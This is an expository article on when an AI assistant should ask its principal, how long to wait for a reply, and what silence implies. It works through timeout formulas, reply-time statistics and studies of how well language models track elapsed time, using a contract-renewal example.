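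When the reply rate rises over time, a deadline can make acting immediately better than waiting. If the principal will look at their messages at some point in the next ten hours and the offer expires in six, asking and waiting until the deadline loses 0.6. The deadline cuts off the later hours, when a reply was most likely, and the earlier hours were worth waiting through only because of those later ones. The assistant should renew immediately if the deadline is less than eight hours away.

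The supplier might also withdraw the offer without warning. The assistant would then lose the value of renewing, which is 1, so a withdrawal rate of μ per hour adds μ to the wait cost. When the reply rate is 1/4, the prospect of a reply is worth 1.5 per hour, so waiting is worthwhile only if μ is below 1/2, meaning the offer would stay open for more than two hours on average.

Many losses from waiting grow faster as the wait gets longer. A colleague may not mind a ten-minute delay but may miss a train after an hour. Suppose the loss from delaying the contract starts at 1 per hour and increases by 0.1 every hour, while the reply rate stays at 1/4. After five hours the loss reaches 1.5 per hour, and the assistant should stop waiting. Asking with this timeout gains 0.86, compared with 0.4 if the assistant waits indefinitely.

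Shimkin and Mandelbaum give the general rule, which replaces c with the rate at which the wait cost is currently growing and v with the value of a reply arriving now. They show that callers with accelerating wait costs will hang up partway through even if the chance of reaching an operator never falls.

### Human for T hours, then the agent

Scerri and colleagues combined these elements in one model in 2002. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points to this line of work as a source of decision rules for today's agents, which also have to choose when to act, ask, wait or hand over control. The paper adds that the models would have to cover permissions, uncertain results from software tools, and whether an action can be undone.

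The model uses these functions:

- Q_H(t) and Q_A(t) are the expected quality of a decision made at time t by the human and by the agent. They take into account both the chance of a mistake and how much harm it would do.
- P(t) is the probability density of the human's response time, so the area under it up to T is the chance of a response by T.
- W(t) is the total wait cost if the decision comes at time t. It never decreases, and it stops growing at a deadline, when the delay has done all the harm it can.

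A further term covers actions that buy time, such as postponing a meeting. Without it, the expected utility of giving the human until T and then letting the agent decide is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no response by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

The integral covers cases where the human replies in time, and the last term covers the rest. For the contract, Q_H is 7, Q_A is 1 and W(t) is t. With a constant reply rate, an average reply time of 4 hours and a 4-hour timeout, the integral is 3.37 and the last term is −1.10. The total is about 2.26, which is 1.26 better than renewing at once, as in the table.

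Scerri and colleagues note that differentiating the expected utility gives the best time to transfer control. The agent should keep waiting while

h(T) × [Q_H(T) − Q_A(T)] + Q_A′(T) > W′(T),

where Q_A′ and W′ are the rates at which the agent's own decision is improving and the wait cost is growing. If Q_A is constant, this is the stopping rule again. If it is rising, waiting can be worthwhile even when the human is unlikely to respond. An agent choosing a speaker from a list of volunteers, for example, can make a better choice as more people come forward.

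Lemma 1 in their paper addresses whether the agent should ever take the decision back. At any point in the wait, the agent can calculate the expected cost of further waiting if it leaves the decision with the human indefinitely. If that cost ever exceeds the human's advantage in decision quality, a strategy that ends with the agent deciding is better than one that leaves the human in control.

The human should therefore keep control if the response probability is constant and the wait cost doesn't accelerate. The assistant whose principal takes 4 hours on average expects to lose another 4 by waiting, for an advantage of 6, whether it has already waited one hour or twenty. Scerri and colleagues limit the result to cases in which the human already has control. The result also assumes that the agent was right to hand over the decision. If the principal takes 8 hours on average, the expected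 loss exceeds the advantage from the start, and an assistant that has asked by mistake should renew straight away. A designer who adds a timeout to be safe is therefore assuming something about the reply rate or the wait cost, and the timeout can do harm if that assumption is wrong.

For their own office assistants, which kept track of whether people would attend meetings, Scerri and colleagues assumed a constant response rate ρ and a wait cost of ωe^(ωt), which grows exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero gives a timeout of

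T = (1/ω) × ln[ρ × (Q_H − Q_A)/ω²].

With ρ = 1/4, a quality difference of 6 and ω = 0.5, the timeout is about 3.6 hours. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the agent should act at once. When ω is greater than ρ, the wait cost grows faster than the chance that no reply has come shrinks, so an agent with no timeout can expect very large losses.

For a small office meeting with the user at their desk, where responses took five minutes on average, the model predicted an expected utility of 14.8 if the agent decided alone, 41.9 if it asked before deciding, and −277 if it waited indefinitely. When the user was out of the department, waiting indefinitely gave about −60 million. For a large meeting that the user was attending only as a listener, asking someone out of the department gave 14.6, the same as deciding alone. The huge negative numbers come from the assumed exponential, so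 the ranking of the strategies is more informative than the size of the gaps.

Scerri and colleagues also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, again with exponential wait costs. When these costs grew very slowly, it was usually best to leave the decision with whoever would make it best. When they grew quickly, it was usually best to give that person a brief chance to respond before the agent acted.

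### When the agent should ask less

In practice, Scerri and colleagues chose actions using a Markov decision process, which lists the situations an agent could be in, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. A standard algorithm then finds the best action for every situation. Their process for a single meeting had 2,800 situations, mostly because it divided time finely. They changed one parameter at a time and counted the situations in which the best action was to ask the user.

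As the penalty for rescheduling a meeting increased, the number of requests first rose and then fell. The agent could safely reschedule without asking when the penalty was low and safely rule out rescheduling when it was very high, so it needed the user most in between. A fee for renewing the supplier contract would have a similar effect. With a fee of 1, the assistant would be indifferent between renewing and not renewing, and a reply would be worth 6.3. With a fee of 10, renewing would never be worthwhile, so a reply would be worth nothing.

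The agent also asked for input most often at an intermediate value when Scerri and colleagues varied the cost of keeping people waiting in the meeting room. At low values, the agent acted alone because its mistakes did little harm. At high values, it acted alone despite making poor decisions, because a slow reply would have done too much harm. The contract assistant would also act alone if its wait cost doubled to 2 per hour. A reply that took 4 hours on average would no longer be worth waiting for, even though an unwanted renewal would be just as damaging as before.

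The number of requests changed most abruptly with the expected response time. It stayed fairly flat as responses became slower, then dropped sharply and levelled off. The point at which it dropped depended on the penalty for contacting the user. If the penalty was low enough, the agent sometimes asked even when it expected a long wait, but it never asked once the expected wait was long enough.

Scerri and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to the narrow range of differences between the user's decision quality and the agent's. If a reply is worth about the same in most situations, it stops being worth the wait in most of them at about the same response time. Near the drop, a small error in the agent's estimate of the response time could therefore change its behaviour almost completely. The loss would be small, however, because asking and acting have nearly equal value there. If the contract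 assistant expected a reply in 6.5 hours on average when the true average was 5.5, it would renew without asking and forgo a gain of only 0.5.

These counts show how the best policy changes, but not how often a real user would receive a request, because they give rare situations the same weight as common ones. For most of the parameters, small changes from the values that the office assistants used made little difference to the policy. The policy changed much more when Scerri and colleagues varied the value of holding the meeting without the user, although small changes from the assistants' setting again had little effect.

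### Working out the cost of a delay

All of these calculations need a wait cost, and Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, a paper first presented in 1997, provide a way to work one out. Their expected cost of delayed action is the expected utility of the best action now, minus the expected utility of the best action at a later time t:

ECDA(t) = max E[u(A, now)] − max E[u(A, t)].

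Each maximum is over the available actions A, and the best action may change during the delay. Suppose delay only reduces the benefit of a wanted renewal, which starts at 10 and falls by 1 per hour. Renewing without an answer after t hours is then worth 1 − 0.7t, which reaches zero after about 86 minutes. From then on, the assistant's best default is to let the contract lapse. The expected loss from delay rises to 1 and stays there, since letting the contract lapse is always worth 0.

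The result also depends on what Horvitz and Seiver call the default state of control, meaning how the system behaves until someone takes corrective action. Their main example is an accident victim on the way to a trauma centre. A delay does less harm to a bleeding patient if paramedics are giving fluids. Likewise, waiting does little harm in the contract assistant's case if the supplier keeps delivering on the old terms, but a lot if deliveries stop.

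A serious situation isn't always urgent. In one of their cases, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely had a severe and permanent brain injury, for which faster treatment would make little difference. The urgency came from a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, which a surgeon might be able to treat if the patient arrived quickly. An agent that confuses seriousness with urgency could wait too briefly for an answer about an important matter that can safely stay open, or too long for one about a minor matter that needs a prompt decision.

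Someone still has to supply the utilities. Horvitz and Rutledge got theirs by asking an emergency physician to imagine choosing between treatment after a given delay and an instant cure that carried some risk of immediate, painless death. The highest risk the physician would accept measures how bad the delayed treatment is, and the increase in that risk from one delay to a longer one is the loss from the extra wait. They expressed this loss in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. A business could ask a manager how much they would pay to avoid each further hour of delay.

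If the hourly loss from waiting rises over time, the agent also needs to know when the delay began. In the earlier example, the loss started at 1 per hour and rose by 0.1 every hour, which gave a five-hour timeout. If the supplier had already been waiting for three hours when the assistant sent its question, the timeout should be two hours. When the starting time is uncertain, Horvitz and Seiver average the loss from delay over the possible durations.

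The paper also defines a second measure, for cases in which whoever acts after the delay may choose badly. This measure averages over the possible later actions, weighted by their probabilities. The first measure assumes the best possible later action, so it is a lower bound on the loss from delay, not an upper bound as the paper describes it. An agent that assumes its principal will always answer correctly will therefore underestimate what it can lose by waiting.

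## How to model a principal whose reply time is unknown

An assistant often doesn't know its principal's reply rate. The principal may be new, or their habits may have changed since the last question. The longer the assistant waits without an answer, the more likely it is that the principal replies slowly, because one who replies quickly would probably have answered by now.

Suppose half of all principals reply at a constant rate of 1 per hour and the other half at 1/8 per hour, so their average reply times are one hour and eight hours. The contract assistant doesn't know which kind it has, so its first estimate of the reply rate is the average, about 0.56 per hour. After two hours of silence, the chance that the principal is a fast one has dropped from 50% to 15%, and the estimate has dropped to 0.25, though the principal's actual rate hasn't changed. After about 3.4 hours, the estimate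 reaches 1/6, the rate below which waiting for the contract answer isn't worthwhile. An assistant that knew which kind it had would wait for a fast principal until the reply came, and would not ask a slow one at all.

The estimate falls in this way whatever the assistant believed at the start, as long as it was unsure. If the true rate is a constant λ, the chance of hearing nothing for t hours is e^(−λt). The assistant multiplies the weight it gives to each possible rate by this factor, which shrinks fastest for the highest rates. Differentiating the resulting average gives

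d/dt E[λ | silence until t] = −Var(λ | silence until t).

The variance measures how uncertain the assistant still is, and it can't be negative. The more uncertain the assistant is, the faster it lowers its estimate of the reply rate. If it already knows the rate, it doesn't lower the estimate at all. As before, this assumes that a yes takes as long to arrive as a no.

### A constant rate that the assistant has to estimate

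The gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about a rate. It has two parameters, a shape α and a rate β, and its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ). Multiplying this by e^(−λt) leaves the formula unchanged except that β becomes β + t. The average of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate, so after t hours of silence the predicted reply rate is

α/(β + t).

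The assistant should stop when this falls to c/v, which gives a timeout of

T = αv/c − β.

If T is zero or negative, the assistant should not ask. With α = 2 and β = 4, the timeout for the contract is 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 hours. The predicted rate is 2/(t + 4), the same as in the earlier example of a falling rate, so asking gains 2.67 with the timeout and 2 without one, as before. The assistant should do the same thing in both cases, although the principal's own rate could have been falling in that example, while here it is constant and only the estimate falls.

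The two parameters act as a record of past experience, here two replies in four hours of waiting. An assistant that had seen 20 replies in 40 hours would start from the same estimate of 1/2 but wait up to 80 hours, because a few silent hours are weak evidence against a long record. With α = 1/2 and β = 1, the starting estimate is still 1/2 but the timeout is only two hours. An assistant should therefore be less patient with a principal it hardly knows, even if its estimate of the reply rate is the same.

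The average reply time is β/(α − 1), or four hours. This is longer than the two hours suggested by the average rate of 1/2 per hour, because the slowest principals add very long waits. If α is 1 or less, the average reply time is infinite, even though the principal is certain to reply eventually. An assistant that compared the average wait with its six-hour limit would then never ask, even though asking with a two-hour timeout gains about 1.07 when α = 1/2 and β = 1.

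### Messages that nobody sees

A principal may also never see the question, perhaps because it went to a spam folder or an account they no longer check. Scerri and colleagues note that an agent that hands over a decision by email may not know whether the user has read the message.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the principal never sees the contract question, and that otherwise they reply at a constant rate, after two hours on average. The chance of no reply by time t is 0.2 + 0.8e^(−t/2). The first term is the unseen messages and the second is the ones that the principal will still answer. The reply rate is therefore

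h(t) = ½ × 0.8e^(−t/2) / (0.2 + 0.8e^(−t/2)).

This equals 1/6 when the fraction is one third, which happens when e^(−t/2) = 1/8. So the timeout is 2 × ln 8, or about 4.2 hours. By then, the chance that the message is lost has risen from 20% to 67%. Asking with this timeout gains 1.97. With no timeout, the assistant would wait forever 20% of the time.

If u is the chance that the message is never seen and r is the reply rate otherwise, the timeout is

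T = (1/r) × ln[(1 − u)(rv − c)/(uc)].

A 5% chance of a lost message gives a timeout of 7.3 hours, and a 1% chance gives 10.6 hours. If messages are never lost, the assistant should wait for as long as it takes. Even a rare delivery failure therefore justifies a timeout. If more than two thirds of messages go unseen, the question isn't worth asking.

The same reasoning applies to Mandelbaum and Shimkin's callers, who suspect the system has lost their call, and to the purchasing agent's failed searches in Wang and colleagues' model.

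An assistant that has heard nothing for four hours can't tell whether the principal is slow or the message was lost, but the two cases call for different responses. A second message will probably annoy a slow principal. If the first message was lost, a second one through another channel is worth sending for the same reason the first was. A read receipt would help distinguish the two cases. If the assistant learned after four hours that the principal had opened the question, it should keep waiting, because the average remaining wait would again be two hours.

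### A rule that needs no distribution

An agent that doesn't know how long replies take can still limit its losses. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who can rent skis every day or buy them once, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. The standard advice is to rent until the fees add up to the purchase price, and then buy. For an agent, waiting another hour is like renting for another day, and giving up on a reply worth v is like buying. The agent should wait until its losses from waiting, at c per hour, add up to v, which takes v/c hours, or six hours for the contract.

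An agent that follows this rule never loses more than twice the smallest possible loss, where losses are measured from what it would get with an instant reply. If the agent knew in advance that the reply would arrive at time X, it could lose only the smaller of cX, by waiting for the reply, and v, by taking the default at once. When X is at most v/c, an agent following the rule loses cX, which is the smallest possible loss. When X is greater, it loses v by waiting and another v by giving up the reply, for a total of 2v, while the smallest possible loss is v.

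No other fixed timeout has a better guarantee. If an agent gives up at time T and the reply would have come a moment later, the agent loses cT + v. An agent that knew the reply time would have lost only cT or v, whichever is smaller, and cT + v is at least twice that amount.

An agent can do better by choosing its timeout at random. Let B = v/c and draw the timeout T between 0 and B with density

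p(T) = e^(T/B) / (B(e − 1)).

We measure losses in hours of waiting, so giving up the reply loses B. If the reply would come at x, and x is at most B, the expected loss has two parts. Timeouts before x contribute the integral of (T + B) × p(T) from 0 to x, which is x × e^(x/B)/(e − 1). Later timeouts contribute x multiplied by their probability, which is x × (e − e^(x/B))/(e − 1). The sum is x × e/(e − 1), or about 1.58 times x, the smallest possible loss. The ratio is the same if x is greater than B. For the contract, the random timeout averages about 3.5 hours. The guarantee holds only if the reply time doesn't depend on the timeout the agent draws.

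These guarantees limit the loss, but they don't make asking worthwhile. If the principal would have replied after seven hours, the six-hour rule leaves the contract assistant with 1 − 6 = −5, whereas renewing at once would have been worth 1. For several principals, the table shows how much the six-hour rule and the best timeout each gain over renewing at once.

| Principal | Best timeout | Gain with best timeout | Gain with 6-hour rule |
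|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown constant rate, α = 2, β = 4 | 8 hours | 2.67 | 2.64 |
| 20% of messages unseen, otherwise 2 hours on average | 4.2 hours | 1.97 | 1.84 |
| Known constant rate, average 4 hours | None | 2 | 1.55 |
| Known constant rate, average 8 hours | Don't ask | 0 | −1.06 |
| Replies at a random moment within 10 hours | None | 1 | −0.6 |

The rule comes close to the best result for the first two principals, whose predicted reply rates start high and then fall. It does badly when the principal is reliably slow, or when a reply becomes more likely as time passes. An assistant that knows either of these things about its principal should use that knowledge instead of the rule.

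### Learning from past requests

An assistant can estimate the reply rate from a log of its past requests, but the log will include requests it abandoned. Suppose it sent ten questions and the principal answered eight, with reply times totalling 16 hours. The assistant gave up on the other two after eight hours each. The eight replies took two hours on average, but that is too low an estimate of the reply time because it leaves out the 16 hours the assistant spent waiting for the other two.

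Statisticians call the two abandoned requests censored observations. The assistant doesn't know their reply times, but it does know that both were longer than eight hours. If the rate is a constant λ, a reply after t hours contributes λ × e^(−λt) to the probability of the whole log, and a request abandoned after t hours contributes e^(−λt). Multiplying all ten gives

λ^8 × e^(−32λ),

which is highest at λ = 8/32. The estimated rate is the number of replies divided by all the hours spent waiting, and the average reply time is four hours. Counting the abandoned requests as replies that took eight hours would give 3.2 hours, which is still too low.

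A wrong estimate of the average reply time can change an assistant's decision about whether to ask. If a reply is worth 3 and each hour of waiting subtracts 1, an assistant that assumes a two-hour average will ask, expecting to gain 1. If the true average is four hours and the assistant has no timeout, it will lose 1 on average.

An assistant that starts with the gamma distribution can update it by adding the number of replies to α and the hours of waiting to β. If it began with α = 2 and β = 4, the log would raise them to 10 and 36. The predicted rate would be 0.28, and the timeout for the next contract question would be 24 hours. The assistant would now expect slower replies than at first, but it should wait longer because it is more certain that they will come.

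That 24-hour timeout depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate, because the log contains no waits longer than eight hours. If the principal never saw the two unanswered questions, further waiting would have been useless. An assistant can test the assumption by keeping a question open after taking the default and recording any late answer. It can also estimate a separate rate for each stage of the wait. For the third hour, for example, it would divide the number of replies that came in that hour by the total time it spent waiting in that hour across all requests. This uses the abandoned requests without assuming a constant rate. But both rate estimates will be misleading if the assistant gives up early because it has learned that the principal is on holiday, since the requests it abandons are then the ones with the slowest replies.

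An assistant also learns nothing about a principal it never asks. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, studied this problem for a robot that can ask people in nearby offices where it is. The robot estimates each person's availability, meaning the chance that they answer, and counts a timeout as no answer. In a simulation with two people whose true availabilities were 70% and 40%, the robot started out assuming that neither would ever answer. When it always followed its current best plan, it learned very slowly because the plan didn't include asking. When it mixed in random actions, it estimated 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs.

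Availability in this sense depends on how long the robot waits. A person who replies after two hours on average will seem 39% available to an agent that waits one hour and 86% available to one that waits four. Rosenthal and colleagues also assume that an unanswered question has no penalty, since it presumably didn't bother anyone. Their robot can therefore more readily ask people who may not be there, whereas the contract assistant loses something for every hour it waits to find out.

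### How quickly people reply

Email provides the most data on reply times. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied about two million Yahoo Mail users, looking at pairs in which each person had sent the other at least five replies. The most common reply time was two minutes, half of the replies came within 47 minutes, and more than 90% came within a day. But the average was over 19 hours, because a few replies took extremely long.

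If the contract assistant's principal replied in this pattern, waiting indefinitely would be a serious mistake, because the average wait is far longer than six hours. But waiting 47 minutes would gain at least 0.5 × 6 − 0.8 = 2.2. These times cover only messages that people answered. Users replied to about a quarter of their email, counting advertisements and spam, on days when they received little, and to less than 5% on days with about 100 messages. If a principal answered only a quarter of the assistant's questions, the 47-minute wait would gain almost nothing.

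Users who received more email replied faster to the messages they did answer. An agent that recorded only the replies it received could therefore conclude that a principal had become more responsive when they were ignoring more of its questions.

The median reply time was 28 minutes for replies from phones and 62 minutes for those from desktop computers. It was 56 minutes for messages with attachments and 32 minutes for those without, so an agent may have to wait longer if it asks its principal to read a document. Replies were much slower for email that arrived at night or on a weekend.

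The gamma model can allow for the principal's off-hours by counting only the hours in which the principal might answer. Suppose the assistant asks at four in the afternoon, the principal works until five and returns at nine the next morning, and the supplier is closed overnight, so waiting does no harm. By ten that morning, 18 hours have passed, but only two were working hours. With α = 2 and β = 4, the predicted rate is 2/(4 + 2) = 1/3, and the assistant should keep waiting. If it counted every hour, its eight-hour timeout would expire at midnight, nine hours before the principal returned.

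Kooti and colleagues found that the best single predictor of a person's reply time was their own past median. They used this and other information to predict which of three equally common groups a reply would fall into: under 15 minutes, 15 to 164 minutes, or longer. Their program was right a little under 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When distinguishing only the fastest group from the slowest, it was right about 80% of the time.

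Researchers disagree about very long delays. In 2005, Albert-László Barabási argued in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* that email reply times follow a power law, in which the probability of a delay falls as a power of its length. Very long delays are then much more common than they would be with a constant reply rate. A later paper, *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, found a similar pattern in letters that Darwin, Einstein and Freud answered, with the probability proportional to the delay to the power −3/2. The gamma model with α = 1/2 has the same tail. If that tail continued forever, the average reply time would be infinite, and an assistant's running average would climb as its log grew.

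Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral, in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, reanalysed Barabási's university email data and rejected the power law, finding that a mixture of two log-normal distributions fits better. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve.) The larger peak is typically at about an hour and the smaller one at about two days. *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"* objected that the log-normal improves the fit mainly for short delays, while the original claim was about long ones. The data can't fully settle the question. They record who wrote to whom and when, but not which messages were replies, so an unrelated email sent three days later counts as a three-day reply.

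The dispute matters little for the contract, because the assistant will have stopped waiting long before the second day. It matters more when delay does less harm. If each hour subtracted only 0.05, a two-day wait would take 2.4 from a reply's value of 6, and a second peak at two days could make the wait worthwhile.

People notice phone messages quickly, though noticing a message isn't the same as answering it. In *I'll be there for you*, Dingler and Pielot (2015) collected more than 55,000 messages from 42 people over two weeks. The participants were attentive to messages for about 12 hours a day, and 75% of their inattentive periods ended within five minutes. In *AttenTrack* (2025), people took longer to open survey prompts on their phones when they were concentrating harder on something else. Each step up the study's attention scale added about 49 seconds, though the increase was smaller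 at higher levels. A delay of this size hardly affects the contract but would use up most of a 60-second timeout.

An agent may learn little about a principal's availability from when they were last online. In *Didn't You See My Message?* (2014), Pielot, de Oliveira and colleagues studied 24 phone users and found that the time a person last opened WhatsApp was barely better than chance at predicting whether they would see a new message within a few minutes. A combination of seven signals, based on data such as screen activity and the ringer setting, was right 70.6% of the time. They also cite evidence that people can be more receptive to messages when their status is set to unavailable, because they assume that anyone who writes anyway has something important to say.

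Reply time also depends on the question. For their office assistants, Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box at their workstation and an hour to answer on a Palm handheld computer. Deciding whether to give a research presentation took about two days because users needed time to think. If replies to the contract question took as long as in the first or second case, asking would gain about 5.9 or 5, respectively. If they took as long as in the third, with a constant reply rate, the assistant should not ask. A single average of all a principal's past replies would hide these differences.

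Of these figures, only those for the office assistants describe replies to software agents, and they are estimates from 2002. A principal may answer an agent sooner than ordinary email because they want the result of the task they just gave it, or later because they started the agent so they could do something else. Once an agent's own log has enough entries, it is therefore a better guide than figures from email.

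### Whether a language model knows how long it has waited

All these rules assume that the agent knows how much time has passed, but a language model computes nothing while it waits for input. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, point out that when the next message arrives, the model can infer the length of the gap only from time markers or the message itself. The length of the message is a poor clue, since a user may spend an hour on one sentence or paste in ten pages in a second.

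Models have also been poor at estimating their own working time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models to predict how long tasks would take them. The median estimate was 6.1 times too high for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too high for GPT-4o, and models often predicted minutes for work that took seconds. Garikaparthi argues that models have no grounding for estimating users' response times either. Their training data includes a great deal about how long things take people, but they don't experience the waits.

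Newer models estimate elapsed time much better if they can see a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent models how long they had just spent on a task. With timestamps and other cues in the record, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without those cues, its estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and GPT-6 Astra's and Claude Fable 5.1's were off by about 2.6. When the models could call a tool that reported the elapsed time, their answers were almost exact.

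An error of this size would matter more when the risk is a lost message than when the principal's reply rate is unknown. If the contract assistant misjudged the time by a factor of 2.6, it would apply its eight-hour timeout for an unknown rate after about 3 or 21 hours, and the gain from asking would fall from 2.67 to 2.3 or 2.5. For a lost message, the 4.2-hour timeout would become 1.6 or 10.8 hours, and the gain would fall from 1.97 to 1.4 or 1.0.

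An agent may know how much time has passed and still fail to act on it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on conversations in which a user returned after a gap and asked about something the agent had looked up earlier. The agent had to decide whether to look it up again. Without timestamps, the models agreed with human judgments about as often as chance (50%), and the best barely exceeded 55%. With timestamps, none got above 65%. The models made more new lookups in longer conversations, as if they were judging the age of information by how many messages had followed it. Reminding them to consider elapsed time had little effect, but training them on examples helped a lot. A contract assistant with this weakness might receive a yes after six hours and renew without rechecking the price it looked up that morning.

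*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found a similar weakness in negotiations where pairs of agents had four to six minutes to agree on a job offer. The agents often did much better when they were told the remaining time at every turn than when they knew only the total. They nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns, so their difficulty was in tracking time rather than bargaining.

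Models now differ greatly in how well they keep to a set time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on tasks for periods from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable typically worked only 1.9 times longer. In one run, Fable was given 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and it counted the 75 seconds from then. An agent that did this while waiting for a reply would start its timeout late. In some runs, Astra appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up. This was a fault in an experiment about working for the full period, but an agent waiting for a reply should do the same if it has no work left.

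A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the timeout outside the model. The surrounding software can record when the agent sent the question, wake the agent when the reply arrives or the timeout expires, and report how many hours have passed. The model still has to estimate the value of a reply and the loss from waiting, but it doesn't have to keep track of the time.

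## What silence tells an agent about the principal's wishes

Silence is evidence of what the principal wants when a yes and a no take different amounts of time to arrive. The contract assistant has assumed so far that they take equally long, so its estimate stays at 70% however long the silence lasts. If a principal who is content with the renewal may see no need to write back, while one who objects may answer at once, silence suggests approval. If the principal instead confirms good news in seconds and puts off writing a refusal, silence suggests an objection. Either kind of evidence can change the best default, but even strong evidence of approval is not permission.

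### Why a principal may be silent

There are five main causes:

1. The question never reached the principal.
2. The principal received the question but hasn't read it.
3. The principal has read it and is undecided.
4. The principal approves but hasn't bothered to answer.
5. The principal objects but hasn't written back yet.

The first two causes of silence usually have nothing to do with what the principal wants. The same goes for a reply that gets lost, for example because the principal answered in a different thread. An undecided principal will eventually approve or object, so the agent can count them with whichever group they will join. If refusals take more thought than approvals, undecided principals will more often turn out to be objectors.

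*The consent gap*, by the charity America's ToothFairy, describes a similar mix among parents who don't return consent forms for dental care at school. Clinics told the charity that the form often never made it home, or that the parent was overwhelmed, didn't understand the offer or feared a bill. A parent who fears a bill may approve of the treatment, and could have said yes if the form had included a sentence about the price.

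### How much silence should change the estimate

Let u be the chance that the principal hasn't seen the question. Let a be the probability that an approving principal who has seen it would have answered by now, and b the same probability for an objecting one. An approving principal is silent with probability u + (1 − u)(1 − a), and an objecting one with probability u + (1 − u)(1 − b). The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

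LR = [u + (1 − u)(1 − a)] / [u + (1 − u)(1 − b)].

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies the odds of approval by this ratio. The assistant starts with a 70% probability of approval, so the initial odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

Suppose u is 0.2, and approvers would have answered by now with probability 0.5 and objectors with probability 0.9. Allowing for u, an approver would be silent with probability 0.6 and an objector with probability 0.28. Silence is therefore 2.14 times as likely from an approver, which raises the odds of approval from 2.33 to 5 and the probability from 0.70 to 0.83. Renewing is still the best default, and the case for it is stronger than before.

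If the two speeds are reversed, the ratio is 0.28/0.6, or 0.47, and the estimate falls to 0.52. The assistant should then let the contract lapse, because renewing is the better choice only when the estimate is above two thirds. An assistant that had the speeds backwards would renew here, for an expected value of −4.4, and would let the contract lapse in the first case, forgoing an expected value of 5.

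If a and b are equal, the ratio is 1 and the agent learns nothing from silence about the principal's wishes. This is true whether the principal answers 95% of questions within the hour or only 10%, as long as their yeses and noes arrive at the same speed.

Unseen messages limit how much the assistant can learn from silence. An approver's probability of silence is at most 1, and an objector's is at least u, the chance that a message goes unseen, so the ratio of the two can't exceed 1/u. With u at 0.2, the limit is 5, and silence can't raise the estimate above 0.92. By the same reasoning, the ratio can't fall below u, and the estimate can't fall below 0.32. For silence alone to make the assistant 99% sure, the ratio must be at least 42, which requires that fewer than 2.4% of messages go unseen.

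### How the evidence changes during the wait

Suppose the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 are for the first two hours, and each kind of principal replies at a constant rate after seeing the question. Approvers then take 2.9 hours on average to reply, and objectors take 52 minutes. The estimated probability that the principal approves peaks at just under 0.84 after about two and a half hours of silence, falls to 0.74 after eight hours, and is back at 0.70 after a day. By then almost anyone who had seen the question would have answered it, so the principal has most likely not seen it.

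If the speeds are reversed, the best default changes from renewing to refraining after 15 minutes, and back to renewing after about nine hours. An assistant that treated each further hour of silence as a stronger sign of refusal would be wrong for most of that time.

The estimate doesn't return to its starting value if some principals read the question and never answer. If half of the approvers who read the question never answer and every objector who reads it eventually answers, the ratio settles at 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the estimate at 0.875.

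The new estimate also changes the value of a reply. At 0.83, a reply has a 17% chance of preventing a loss of 20, so it is worth 3.3. At 0.52, where the default is to refrain, it has a 52% chance of gaining 10, so it is worth 5.2. Both values are below the original 6, so the reply rate needed to justify waiting rises from 0.17 per hour to 0.30 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

When yeses and noes arrive at different speeds, the assistant must use the reply rate of the principals whose answer would change its action. If it is going to renew by default, only the objectors' rate matters, because a yes changes nothing. After two silent hours in the first case, an objector who hasn't answered has a 29% chance of having seen the question, and the reply rate for silent objectors is 0.33 per hour. Multiplied by 3.3, this gives 1.1, slightly above the wait cost of 1, so the assistant should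 wait about six more minutes. The average rate for all silent principals is only 0.25, and using it would have made the assistant stop already. If the default is to refrain, only the approvers' rate matters. In the reversed case, the assistant should stop after about 2.6 hours.

### Trainers who reward and trainers who punish

A dog can take a trainer's lack of response as approval if the trainer only punishes, or as a sign of a mistake if the trainer only gives treats. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) describes software agents that make this distinction. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives a longer account with further experiments.

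In their model, the trainer judges whether the agent's action was right, and is mistaken with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ+ if the action seemed right and μ− if it seemed wrong. The probability of silence is therefore

(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− after a right action, and

εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− after a wrong one.

If a trainer stays silent after 10% of the actions they judge right (μ+ = 0.1) and 90% of those they judge wrong (μ− = 0.9), they mostly teach by reward. With a 5% chance of misjudging an action (ε = 0.05), silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. Swapping μ+ and μ− describes a trainer who mostly punishes, and silence is then about six times as likely after a right action. The model doesn't account for a trainer who isn't looking, but the trainer's mistakes similarly limit how much an agent can infer from silence. At a 5% error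 rate, silence can be at most 19 times as likely after one kind of action as after the other.

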